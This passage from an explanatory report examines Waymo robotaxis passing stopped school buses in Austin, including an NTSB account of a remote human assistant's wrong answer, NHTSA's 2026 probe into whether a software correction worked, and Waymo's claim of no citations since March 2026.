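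Violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district reported another citation by 1 December, its 20th of the school year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case on 12 January with a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from the human fallback. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Since the car had already stopped, lack of time was not the obvious problem. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March.

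In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. The correction therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and almost a year had passed since. About 86% of the incidents would have come after the correction if the monthly rate had stayed the same, and about 55%, still a majority, if the rate had fallen by 80%. An exact estimate would also have to allow for school holidays and changes in miles driven.

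Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A violation leads to a citation only if someone reports it and the authorities act on it, and schools were closed for part of that period.
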